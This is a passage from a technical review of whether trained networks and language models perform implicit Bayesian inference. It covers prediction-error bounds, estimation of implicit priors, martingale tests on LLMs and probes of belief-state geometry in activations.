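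### Small errors and the prior

Under the mechanism reading, "approximates" can refer to a calculation that would reach the exact answer if it ran for longer. Rescorla describes such a model of anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates too close to an arbitrary number they have just seen. The model draws a chain of samples that starts at that number and moves gradually towards the Bayesian answer. If the chain stops early, the estimate remains too close to the starting number.

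Under the other readings, the term usually means that the predictions are close. The standard measure is the relative entropy between the joint law P of the Bayesian model and the joint law Q of the network:

D = Σ P(s) log₂(P(s)/Q(s))

The sum is over all sequences s of a given length. D is the expected extra loss, in bits per sequence, from predicting data from P with the network instead of with P itself. Training the network on data from P reduces D.

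A small D doesn't imply that the network's implicit prior is close to the prior behind P. Without restrictions on the hypotheses, the priors can be completely different even when D is zero. This can also happen when every hypothesis must be i.i.d., if the context is limited. For example, a prior over three coins can give the same predictions as the uniform prior for up to five tosses.

Even if the restrictions identify the prior, a small error in the predictions can be consistent with a large difference in the prior. Suppose the only allowed hypotheses are coins with biases 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51. The exact joint distribution of two tosses is enough to identify their weights. Now compare a prior that puts all its weight on the fair coin with one that splits it equally between the other two coins. The priors have no hypothesis in common, but over 100 tosses D is less than 0.001 bits, and we would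 need more than ten thousand sequences of 100 tosses to tell them apart with much confidence. The difference is harmless for most bets on the next toss because the three coins are so similar. But it matters if we want to know how much weight the network gives to "the coin is exactly fair", since that weight could be anywhere from 0 to 1 at almost the same training loss.

### Histories that training hardly ever shows

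Even when D is small, the network's prediction errors can be large after rare histories. By the chain rule, D is the sum, over all histories, of the network's error after each history times the probability of that history. The error after a history h is therefore at most D/P(h). If D is 0.001 bits and the history has probability 0.1, the error is at most 0.01 bits, so the network's probability for the next toss differs from the correct one by less than 0.06. If the history is much rarer, D/P(h) is much larger, and the bound allows large errors.

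*A Research Question*, a short research note, gives an example with the two coins of biases 1/3 and 2/3. A network trains on sequences from these coins and then sees a sequence in which half the tosses are ones. Suppose the two coins are equally common in training, and the sequence has 50 ones in 100 tosses. Under either coin, each such sequence has probability (1/3)⁵⁰ × (2/3)⁵⁰ = (2/9)⁵⁰. There are about 10²⁹ such sequences, so their total probability is about 0.0002, or roughly one training sequence in 4,500.

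The exact Bayesian model predicts another 1 with probability 1/2 after such a history, because the evidence for the two coins is balanced. Suppose the network instead gives a probability of 0.99. This adds an average of 2.3 bits to the loss each time such a history occurs, but only 0.0005 bits per training sequence, out of a total loss of about 94 bits. The network would have to give one of the two outcomes a probability of about 2⁻⁹³ for the mistake to add even 0.01 bits per sequence. With 500 ones in 1,000 tosses, the probability of the history falls to about 7 × 10⁻²⁸, so no training set will contain an example.

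The exact Bayesian model also predicts badly if the coin is fair. Its odds in favor of the coin with bias 2/3 over the other coin are 2 to the power of the number of ones minus the number of zeros. After 510 ones in 1,000 tosses, these odds are about a million to one, so the model gives another 1 a probability of almost exactly 2/3. An equal mixture of the two coins would give the correct probability of 1/2, but Bayes' rule shifts most of the weight to one coin once one outcome is a few tosses ahead. The note defines implicit Bayesian inference by predictions on data like the training data, so a network that meets the definition might predict fair-coin tosses as badly as the Bayesian model, or better or worse.

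For example, suppose the network behaves as if it gave a prior weight of 0.001 to a fair coin and the rest to the two training coins. This raises the log loss by at most log₂(1/0.999), or 0.0014 bits, per sequence of any length, so training would do little to correct it. After 50 ones in 100 tosses, the fair coin has a posterior weight of about 0.27. After 510 ones in 1,000, its weight is practically 1, and the network predicts another 1 with probability 1/2, while the exact model gives 2/3.

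Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which a predictor learns a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt made of many examples strung together is improbable as a training document, and longer prompts are even less probable. So for any positive ε and any sufficiently long prompt, there is another joint law that is within relative entropy ε of the original but gives the wrong answer after that prompt. The result doesn't show that training finds such a law. A real network uses the same weights for all histories, which makes it hard to change one prediction without affecting others, so its behaviour after rare histories depends largely on its architecture and training procedure. Reizinger and colleagues call these inductive biases, and found that small networks with the same test loss could differ widely on prompts that never occur in training.

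## Reading an implicit prior out of a trained network

We can infer little from a low training loss about how a network continues rare histories, but we can observe its continuations directly. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses such continuations to estimate a network's implicit prior. The networks it studies are trained on data from a program that draws a hidden task, such as a coin's bias, from a known prior and then generates observations from that task. Because training is imperfect, a network's implicit prior may differ from the program's.

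### Generating data from an empty prompt

Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, comes from earlier work by Fortini and Petrone. For a coin, it starts with an empty prompt, draws the first toss with the probability that the network predicts, and adds the result to the prompt. It then draws the second toss from the new prediction and continues for a few hundred tosses. The distribution of the share of ones over many such continuations estimates the implicit prior. Starting from a non-empty prompt gives the posterior after that prompt.

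If the network's joint distribution is exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem implies that the long-run share of ones has the same distribution as the prior over coins. Laplace's rule corresponds to a uniform prior, so the histogram of shares is flat.

Aswadi and colleagues trained a small transformer on tosses of coins with uniformly distributed biases and had it generate 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each. From an empty prompt, the shares of ones closely followed the uniform distribution. For a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the exact posterior is Beta(6, 28), whose density is proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷, with mean 0.176 and standard deviation 0.064. The network's continuations followed this distribution closely too. Stopping after 450 tosses makes little difference, since exact predictions would give a standard deviation of 0.062.

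They take the two matches together as evidence that the network encodes the training prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. But the updating needs no separate evidence, because continuing a prompt is the same as drawing whole sequences from the network's joint distribution and keeping those that begin with the prompt, which is what conditioning means. The second histogram is useful because it covers other histories. Under Laplace's rule, a particular sequence of 5 ones and 27 zeros has a probability of about 1 in 6.6 million, so continuations from an empty prompt would practically never include it.

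The flat histogram would be weak evidence by itself. Suppose a predictor applied Laplace's rule to pairs of tosses, with the second toss in each pair always matching the first. Its histogram from an empty prompt would also be flat, although its predictions would be very different from those of Laplace's rule.

### Memorizing and generalizing priors

The main experiments use three kinds of task. In the urn task, the network's input is a series of draws from an urn with 12 kinds of ball in unknown proportions. In linear regression, the input is pairs of an input and a noisy output, and the hidden task is a list of eight coefficients. In the Markov chain task, the input is a sequence of states from a ten-state chain with unknown transition probabilities. Aswadi and colleagues estimate the task from a continuation using the ball frequencies for the urn, a least-squares fit for regression (with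 the experimenter supplying the inputs), and the transition frequencies for the Markov chain.

| | Urns | Regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training tasks | 1 to 4,096 | 1 to 65,536 | 4 to 2,048 |
| Parameters in the network | 118,000 | 3.5 million | 100,000 |
| Length of prompt | 16 draws | 8 pairs | 8 states |
| Length of continuation | 239 draws | 56 pairs | 400 states |
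| Continuations per prompt | 100 | 100 | 128 |

Before training each network, they drew a fixed set of tasks and generated each training sequence from a task in that set. This gives two natural candidates for the implicit prior. The memorizing prior gives equal weight to each task in the training set and none to any other. The generalizing prior is the continuous distribution from which they drew the training tasks, so it covers all possible tasks. The best possible predictor of the training data uses the memorizing prior, however many tasks there are.

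With few training tasks (eight for urns and regression, four for Markov chains), the estimated prior matched the memorizing prior, and the posterior after prompts from the training tasks matched the one that follows from the memorizing prior. As the number of tasks grew, the posterior moved towards the one that follows from the generalizing prior. Raventós and colleagues had already found this shift in 2023 by comparing predictions. The shift means that a network's implicit prior can differ from the prior that generated its training data, even when both cover the same hypotheses. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, since 2,048 transition tables contain 184,320 free probabilities and the network for Markov chains has only about 100,000 parameters.

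The implicit prior can also change during training. With 32 tasks in the urn and regression settings, or eight in the Markov chain setting, the posterior first approached the generalizing version and later moved to the memorizing one. Aswadi and colleagues trained one network for each setting, so it is unclear how much the timing would vary between training runs.

The match was looser for Markov chains. The researchers suggest that a table with 90 free probabilities is a lot for such a small network to track. Their method of estimating the table probably also contributes, because it adds one imaginary transition from every state to each of the ten states. A continuation of 400 states visits each state about 40 times, so the ten imaginary transitions pull each row of the table about a fifth of the way towards equal probabilities.

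In regression, the estimated posterior matched neither candidate when prompts came from tasks outside the eight used in training. Aswadi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network follows some third posterior or its joint law violates the conditions under which the method works.

Networks sometimes predict like an exact Bayesian forecaster with the training prior, even on data unlike any they were trained on. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a transformer on symbols that each stand for a pair of states from two independent Markov chains. They then tested it on data that training never included, shuffling the symbols to destroy the independence. The Bayesian forecaster can only fit two independent chains, so its loss stays above that of someone who knows the source. In one setting, after 1,024 symbols, this extra loss was 2.299 bits per symbol for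 the Bayesian forecaster and 2.309 for the transformer.

### Can different priors predict identically?

Aswadi and colleagues argue that comparing a network's predictions with those of candidate models is fragile, because different priors can produce identical predictions. They illustrate this with two priors for a regression with two coefficients. After one observation, both posteriors have the same average coefficients and so give the same point prediction for a new input. The example shows that averages can hide a difference between priors, but the full predictive distributions for that input do differ, because one has a single peak and the other has two.

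For a coin, each prediction is a single probability, so there is nothing else to compare at that step. But a difference between priors can show up later. For example, the uniform prior and an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2113 and 0.7887 give the same predictions for the first three tosses but differ on the fourth.

By de Finetti's theorem, any two different priors over coins give different predictions after some history. The predictions along any single endless history in fact determine the prior. By the chain rule, they give the probability of the first n tosses for every n, which is the average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ under the prior, where k is the number of 1s. This is a polynomial of degree n, so each new toss lets us solve for one more moment. If the history starts 1, 0, for example, the first prediction gives the average of θ, and the second gives the average of θ − θ² and so the average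 of θ². All the moments together determine the prior.

With more than two outcomes, predictions along one history may not be enough to identify the prior. Suppose an urn holds red, blue and green balls, and the unknown share of red is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Under the first prior, blue and green each make up half of the rest. Under the second, the rest is all blue or all green, with equal probability. As long as only red balls appear, both priors give the same probabilities for all three colours. After the first blue ball, green still has a positive probability under the first prior but zero probability under the second.

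Different priors can give the same prediction after some histories, but not after all of them if every hypothesis must be i.i.d. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, by Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes, states that the distribution over a coin's bias is not identifiable from a one-step prediction but is identifiable from long generated sequences. The sequences provide more information only because they reflect the network's one-step predictions after many more histories.

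The difference can also show up in ordinary prediction scores. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on sequences from the first kind of coin. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the transformer trained on the two biases was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian forecasters was 2.290 bits. Both figures have a standard error of 0.015.

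In the urn experiment, the shift from memorizing to generalizing appeared in the estimated posterior but not in the comparison of predictions, because the posterior was estimated from longer histories. The comparison covered only the 16 positions in the prompt, where the network was still close to the memorizing predictor, while the continuations used its predictions at the next 239 positions. The difference in results is therefore not a reason to favour estimating the prior over comparing predictions.

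Predictive Monte Carlo summarizes the network's joint law, and the result depends on what we record. For a network that follows Laplace's rule, recording the share of ones gives a uniform prior over coins. If we record only whether the share exceeds 1/2, the same continuations give the low/high model with weights of 1/2. If we record the whole continuation, they give the sequence model. The continuations support only a claim about the joint law, and getting a prior from it also requires a convention that the hypotheses are coins, urns or Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues therefore claim more than the continuations support when they describe the result as the prior that the network has "internalized".

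### When order matters

A trained network is unlikely to be exactly exchangeable, but a weaker condition is enough for its predictions to settle down in the long run. It says that generating another outcome must not change the next prediction on average:

E[P(1 | x₁, …, xₙ, Xₙ₊₁)] = P(1 | x₁, …, xₙ)

Here Xₙ₊₁ is a toss drawn from the network's own prediction, and the average is over its two possible values. Laplace's rule satisfies this condition. After a single 1, it gives another 1 a probability of 2/3. The next prediction is 3/4 if the toss lands 1 and 1/2 if it lands 0, and the average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

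This is the martingale condition, since a martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. Equivalently, after any history, all future outcomes have the same distribution, although they may depend on each other. Statisticians call such a sequence conditionally identically distributed. Every exchangeable sequence has this property.

The predictions then converge with probability 1, by a theorem of Joseph Doob. Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker call the distribution of the limit, given the history so far, the martingale posterior. Its mean is always the current prediction. For Laplace's rule, the martingale posterior is the ordinary posterior over the coin's bias.

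Without exchangeability, it can be something else. Suppose a predictor's probability of a 1 starts at 1/2 and moves a third of the way towards each result. It is 2/3 after a 1, as in Laplace's rule, but 4/9 after a 1 then a 0, and 5/9 after a 0 then a 1, so the order matters. The predictor satisfies the martingale condition because the expected moves up and down cancel. Its predictions can't settle anywhere between 0 and 1, since each new toss would move them away, so they converge to 0 or 1. Before any tosses, each limit has probability 1/2.

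After a single 1, the martingale posterior assigns probability 1/3 to the limit 0. If we read the limits as coin biases, the limit 0 is a coin that always lands 0, which could not have produced the 1. An equal mixture of a coin that always lands 0 and a coin that always lands 1 would now predict another 1 with certainty, whereas the predictor gives it probability 2/3. The martingale posterior correctly describes the limit of the predictions, but combining it with i.i.d. hypotheses does not reproduce the predictions. We can still decompose the joint law by conditioning on the limit, but the two resulting hypotheses are not i.i.d.

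Predictions can also converge if the martingale condition fails slightly, for example if the total expected drift is finite. Aswadi and colleagues did not check any of these conditions for their networks. They argue that where the result matches a known prior or posterior, the match itself is enough. This is reasonable for the simple tasks but does not help with the unexplained regression result. They also review tests on TabPFN, a network for predicting entries in data tables. Nagler and Rügamer found that it violates the martingale condition. Fortini and colleagues tested whether its total drift is finite, but the results have been inconclusive because the tests need so many generated sequences.

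### The first tests on language models

Falck and colleagues tested the martingale condition on language models in 2024. Theories like that of Xie and colleagues treat in-context learning (learning from examples in a prompt) as Bayesian inference. If these theories are right and the examples are i.i.d., adding examples the model generated to the prompt should not change its predictions on average. Falck and colleagues call such a change an "introspective hallucination", because the model appears to gain knowledge from its own output.

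In one example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the other 50. If the model's predictions drift as it generates results, its forecast for a patient depends on whether it generates that patient's result first or last, even though the order of patients is arbitrary.

In the simplest experiment, the prompt contained 50 tosses of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the models generated either 25 or 100 more. One statistic measured whether the average outcome drifted. Another measured whether the dependence between tosses changed with the distance between them, which it shouldn't. Falck and colleagues compared both with the 95% range for a Bayesian model with a uniform prior. Over 25 tosses, Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mostly stayed within the range, while GPT-4 fell outside it for biases 0.3 and 0.5. Over 100 tosses,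 the models fell outside it more often. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 but worse than the largest GPT-3 model, and Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may have worsened performance.

The models did worse on other data. With 100 normally distributed numbers in the prompt and 50 generated, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition in the paper's highlighted setting. In a task using short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses, where the prompt included 80 patients and the models generated 40, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the Bayesian model.

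For a fair coin, the spread of the generated shares narrowed more slowly with prompt length for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian model, so the two language models learned less from each toss. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after short prompts.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The choice of prior can't explain the failures, since after 50 tosses most reasonable priors over coins give nearly the same results. But their conclusion assumes that the tosses are i.i.d. under every hypothesis, and a string of zeros and ones in a prompt doesn't establish that the order is irrelevant. A forecaster who also considers coins whose bias changes over time could violate the condition they test and still follow Bayes' rule exactly.

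The longer tests are also harder to interpret because small failures accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of abandoning the task at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. Falck and colleagues recognize this and base their case mainly on short continuations.

### The cost of violations in bits

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable, but measure how much this worsens the models' predictions by their extra log loss compared with a Bayesian forecaster. This extra loss averages to the relative entropy when the data come from the Bayesian model.

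If a network's predictions depend on the order of its examples, the expected excess log loss from using one randomly chosen order equals the excess loss of the averaged prediction plus a penalty for not averaging, which is never negative. Suppose the exact prediction is 1/2, and the network gives 0.6 when the examples are in one order and 0.4 when they are in another. The average of the two predictions is right, but each one separately has an excess loss of about 0.03 bits. An exchangeable predictor gives the same prediction in every order, so it has no penalty.

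They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on random symbols, after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions to avoid infinite losses. The Bayesian forecaster used the prior Beta(1/2, 1/2), which gives (k + 1/2)/(n + 1) after k ones in n tosses. After 256 binary symbols, the extra loss on the next one was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Regression was harder, and after 100 examples the smaller model's extra loss on the next digit was 0.13 bits with one input variable and 0.32 with two.

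The 0.020 bits are small compared with the 1 bit of a fair toss, but large compared with the roughly 0.003 bits per toss that an exact Bayesian forecaster typically loses after 256 tosses from not knowing the bias. The smaller model's total loss of about 0.023 bits per toss is roughly what the exact forecaster would lose after 30 tosses, so the model uses the long prompt rather inefficiently.

Much of this inefficiency seems to come from the order of the symbols. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the predictions over different orders, the gap fell to 0.002 bits for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger (measured with the two distributions swapped in the relative entropy, which makes little difference for small gaps). They call the models Bayesian "in expectation" in this sense. But the average is a different predictor from the network people use, and it needs many passes through the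 network for each prediction.

Averaging over orders also doesn't guarantee exchangeability. The predictor with the gambler's fallacy, which gives another 1 a probability of (n − k + 1)/(n + 2), depends only on the counts, so it has no penalty for order, but it fails the martingale condition. After a single 1, it gives the next toss a 1/3 probability of landing 1 and the toss after that a 5/12 probability.

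Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a forecaster who predicts the observed frequency. After four binary symbols, the smaller model's order-averaged predictions were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian forecaster's than to the frequency forecaster's. After 256 symbols this advantage had vanished, because the two forecasters agree by that point. When Laplace's rule replaced the frequency forecaster, the advantage was only 0.017 bits after four symbols and disappeared by 64. Since Laplace's rule is itself Bayesian, as they point out, the comparison rules out prediction from raw frequencies but can't show that a model contains a prior instead of a counting rule.

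The sensitivity to order comes at least partly from how transformers encode position. In small transformers trained from scratch without positional information, reordering the tosses changed the predictions only by rounding error. In the smaller Qwen model, restarting the position numbers at each example reduced the variance due to order about 21-fold but slightly increased the loss.

In practice, the benefit of averaging over orders varies a lot between models. On 3,059 factual questions with supporting passages in different orders, averaging reduced log loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

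### Repeated answers to one question

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the martingale condition to multiple-choice questions. They instruct a model to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and compute the probability of each option at every step. In their main example, Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, which violates the condition, and then stabilized. Adding a few "seed" answers to the prompt, which they sampled separately by asking the question in the ordinary way, greatly reduced the early drift.

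They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B so that predictions for early answers matched the average predictions for answers up to six steps ahead. This reduced the drift on 50 questions from three benchmarks, and adding seeds reduced it further. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
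| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The second row casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' interpretation of the stable distribution as the model's true belief. Without seeds, the repeated answers also stabilize, but they are much less accurate than an ordinary answer, so the instruction to keep answering seems to change the predictions rather than reveal them. Kim and colleagues argue that random seeds leave the average long-run belief unchanged. That would follow if the seeds came from the same prompt as the later answers, but they come from a different one. The jump in accuracy from 50% to 78% is also hard to reconcile with an unchanged average.

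The effect on calibration was mixed. On CommonsenseQA, calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) was 0.107 for ordinary questions, rose to 0.197 with five seeds, and fell to 0.067 with seeds and fine-tuning. On TinyMMLU, it fell from 0.246 to 0.128 with seeds alone and to 0.157 with seeds and fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy the martingale condition without being well calibrated.

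We can also infer little about how uncertain a model is from the fact that it satisfies the martingale condition. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and then always repeats its first answer. After that answer, its probability for A is either 1 or 0, and these average 0.7, so it satisfies the condition exactly. A model that ignores its earlier answers and gives A a probability of 0.7 every time also satisfies it. Under the martingale posterior, all of the repeating model's uncertainty is reducible and none of the other model's is, although both start with the same probability for A and neither has learned anything new about the question.

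## Evidence from a network's internal states

A network's predictions and generated sequences reveal only its joint law, even when predictive Monte Carlo is used to estimate a prior from them. Its activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction, might reveal more, because two networks can make the same predictions through different computations. Researchers have mostly looked for evidence in activations using data from hidden Markov models, for which they can calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe after every history.

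### Hidden states

A hidden Markov model has a set of states that nobody observes. At each step it produces an outcome and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For each outcome x, let T(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model, when in state i, produces x and moves to state j. If the row vector η lists the probabilities of the starting states and **1** is a column of ones, then

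P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = η T(x₁) T(x₂) … T(xₙ) **1**

Every such model is a decomposition whose hypotheses are the processes that begin in each state and whose prior is η. In a mixture of coins, each state is a coin and the state never changes. The belief state is the probability distribution over the current state given the data so far, computed with Bayes' theorem.

The earlier process, which starts with a fair toss and then repeats its last outcome with probability 2/3, can be modeled with different hidden states. In one model, the hidden state is the last outcome. From state 1, the model either produces a 1 and stays, with probability 2/3, or produces a 0 and moves to state 0. In another model, the hidden state is the next outcome. From state 1, this model always produces a 1, then either stays, with probability 2/3, or moves to state 0. In both models, state 0 follows the same rule with 0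 and 1 swapped, and the starting state is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each.

Each sequence has the same probability under both models. But after a 1, an observer using the last-outcome model is certain of the hidden state, while one using the next-outcome model gives the two states probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which is 0.92 bits of uncertainty.

A generalised hidden Markov model keeps the formula above but allows negative numbers in η and the matrices, as long as no sequence gets a negative probability. The belief state becomes a vector that still determines the probability of every future, but its entries need not be the weights of any hypotheses. Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, credit these models to a thesis by D. R. Upper.

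### What the joint law fixes

The smallest linear model of a process is unique up to a change of basis. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) gives a short proof and traces the theorem to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. The probabilities of each history followed by each future form an infinite matrix H, with a row for every history and a column for every future. A linear model with n dimensions factors H as FB, where F has n columns and describes the histories, and B has n rows and describes the futures. So n is at least the rank of H, and in the smallest model it equals the rank. If two smallest models give H = F₁B₁ = F₂B₂, then F₁ = F₂Q for some invertible matrix Q, which translates one model into the other.

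For the repeating process the rank is 2, so both models are as small as possible. If we multiply a belief state in the last-outcome model by

Q = (2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3)

we get the belief state in the next-outcome model. For example, (1, 0) becomes (2/3, 1/3). Riechers and Elliott use the smallest linear model as a standard form, so that they can test whether two very different models produce the same process.

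For a mixture of m coins with different biases, the rank is m. Laplace's rule mixes infinitely many coins, so it has no finite linear model, although a mixture of a few well-chosen coins matches its predictions for a limited number of tosses.

An extra condition can also fix the hidden states, namely that, given the current state, the outcome carries no information about the next state. Like the i.i.d. requirement, this condition is a choice. The next-outcome model meets it, but the last-outcome model does not. According to *On Quantum and Quantum-Inspired Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Filtering* (2025), Vanluyten, Willems and De Moor showed in 2008 that, under certain regularity conditions, the smallest model that meets it is unique apart from the names of its states.

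### Few dimensions but infinitely many states

An ordinary hidden Markov model may need far more states than the smallest linear model of the same process has dimensions. *On the Realization of Hidden Markov Models and Tensor Decomposition* (2020) attributes this to the requirement that transition probabilities be nonnegative.

A process known as FRDN shows how this happens. It produces a's and b's, and each a wipes out the effect of everything before it. The probability that exactly n b's come between one a and the next is

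λⁿ sin²(nα/2)

for every n from 1 upwards. With λ = 0.49 and α = 2,000 radians, the probabilities of one to five b's are 34%, 21%, 0.6%, 2.7% and 2.8%.

A linear model can produce this irregular pattern with something like a clock hand that turns by the angle α at every b. Two real numbers give the hand's position, and each turn multiplies them by the same 2×2 matrix of sines and cosines, some of them negative. Two more numbers account for the steady decay and the chance of no b's at all, so four dimensions are enough.

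An ordinary hidden Markov model can produce the ups and downs only by moving between states. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem for non-negative matrices, a finite set of states can sustain an oscillation only by cycling, so the oscillation repeats after a whole number of steps. Any other oscillation fades relative to the overall decay. The clock hand's oscillation doesn't fade, and since α is not a rational multiple of π, it never repeats. So no model with finitely many states can match the process exactly.

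A model that counts the b's since the last a can match the process on sequences of nine letters using fewer than twenty states.

### Belief states in trained networks

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on a hidden Markov model called Mess3 and found that a linear map from its activations recovered the belief states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the experiment to processes with no finite hidden Markov model. Their main examples are:

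- **Mess3** has three hidden states and three letters. The state stays the same with probability 0.9, and each state produces its own letter with probability 0.85. The belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle.
- **Bloch Walk** has four letters. Its belief states are points in a disc, and each letter pulls the point towards one of four directions. A single quantum bit can generate the process, but no finite hidden Markov model can.
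- **Moon** has three letters and a linear model with three dimensions. Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter (2022), in *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process*, constructed processes of this kind and proved that even a finite quantum memory can't generate them.

Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on these processes and on FRDN, 16 networks in all. Each network had four layers of width 64, read eight letters at a time and learned only to predict the next letter. The data were ordinary sequences of letters, and the experiments used no quantum hardware.

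For every possible context of up to eight letters, the researchers recorded the activations at the last letter in all the layers. They then looked for a single affine map, a matrix L and a constant vector c, such that

belief state ≈ activations × L + c

for all contexts at once. They chose L and c by least squares, giving each context a weight equal to its probability.

The maps recovered the triangle, the disc and Moon's curved arcs. The researchers also compared the angles between pairs of belief states with the angles between their reconstructions, for the transformers and for LSTMs, one of the recurrent types. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three processes. When the target was instead the belief state of a classical approximation that remembers only the last three letters, R² was 0.5 to 0.88 for Mess3, 0.42 to 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon. The fit was poor for untrained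 networks. For Bloch Walk, its error fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 of the 20,000 training epochs.

### What an affine fit leaves open

A good fit implies that the activations contain the smallest geometry, but they may also contain a larger one. The fit therefore supports a weaker claim than Riechers and colleagues' conclusion that networks find the most compact description of their data. Suppose a network tracked the belief states of a much larger classical model that closely matched Bloch Walk. The probabilities of all futures are a linear function of those belief states, so the belief states also determine the position in the disc, and the affine map would recover the disc from them. The poor fit of the three-letter approximation counts against only one rather crude larger model.

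In all three main examples, the belief state is also an affine function of the probabilities for the next letter. For Mess3, the probability of the first letter is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first state. For Bloch Walk, one coordinate of the disc is proportional to the difference between the probabilities of letters 0 and 1, and the other to the difference for letters 2 and 3. A network has to compute these probabilities anyway, because its training depends only on them.

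FRDN is a better test because its belief states have three free coordinates and the next-letter distribution has only one. The affine map also fitted well for all four types of network. However, the map has more than 250 parameters for each coordinate, and there are only 510 contexts of up to eight a's and b's.

The fit can't distinguish the last-outcome model from the next-outcome model either, because the matrix Q turns the belief states of one into those of the other. Even for Mess3, the corners of the triangle are partly a choice. No history raises the belief in any state above about 98.9%, so a slightly smaller triangle also contains every belief state. Its corners are the hidden states of a different three-state model of the same process.

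These experiments also don't provide evidence about a prior over laws. The three main processes are ergodic, so the ergodic decomposition of each has only one hypothesis. The networks' belief states track a hidden state that keeps changing, unlike a coin's fixed bias.

A network trained on coins would pose the same problem as the program that only counts, because the counts of heads and tails determine the posterior weights of both the biases and "low" and "high". Sequences of zero to eight tosses give 45 possible pairs of counts. If the activations depend only on the counts, and the activation vectors for these pairs are linearly independent, an affine map can recover the weights of either model from the activations.

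### A variable that the network doesn't use

Researchers can test whether a decoded variable affects a network's output by changing the activations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using the Mess3 transformer from the 2024 experiment. They fitted one map by ordinary least squares and others by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They also used distributed alignment search, which finds directions by training on the results of interventions. For each method, they measured how well the directions decoded the belief state and how closely the output followed a new belief state when they steered the network to it or copied it in from another input.

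| Method | Decoding error | Intervention error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The map that decoded best had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues explain this with the formula for the weight that least squares gives to each principal direction of the activations:

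weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance along the direction + penalty)

The penalty removes directions along which the activations hardly vary. Without it, such a direction can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance. In the Mess3 network with no penalty, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ had 91.5% of the squared weight.

Testing on held-out data didn't reveal the problem, because the least-squares map still decoded better than the ridge map. In the 2025 experiments, Riechers and colleagues limited the influence of low-variance directions, but they chose the limit by held-out decoding error and did not intervene on the networks. Their maps may therefore rely on directions that the networks don't use.

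The ridge result is good evidence that the Mess3 network uses some representation of the belief state. But in the Mess3 process the belief state is a rescaled next-letter prediction, and the intervention took place just before the output, where any network that outputs predictions must have something that affects them.

### Language models and other controls

Researchers can test earlier layers in large language models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them new. The predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. After that, linear maps decoded the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief state at the last ten positions moved the language models' predictions towards those implied by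 the new state, most reliably when the replacement was made in the last third of the layers.

To find directions for the intervention, Balcells and colleagues predicted the activations from the belief states instead of the reverse. The activations change with the belief state along the resulting directions, so this method should avoid the problem that Emneby and colleagues describe.

For two of the four families of processes, the activations also contained more information about the belief state than the next-letter probabilities do. The researchers changed this extra information without changing the next-letter probabilities, and could decode the change in later layers. They say they don't know whether the change affects predictions of later letters. Such an effect would be decisive, because two belief states with the same next-letter probabilities differ only in what they imply about later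 letters.

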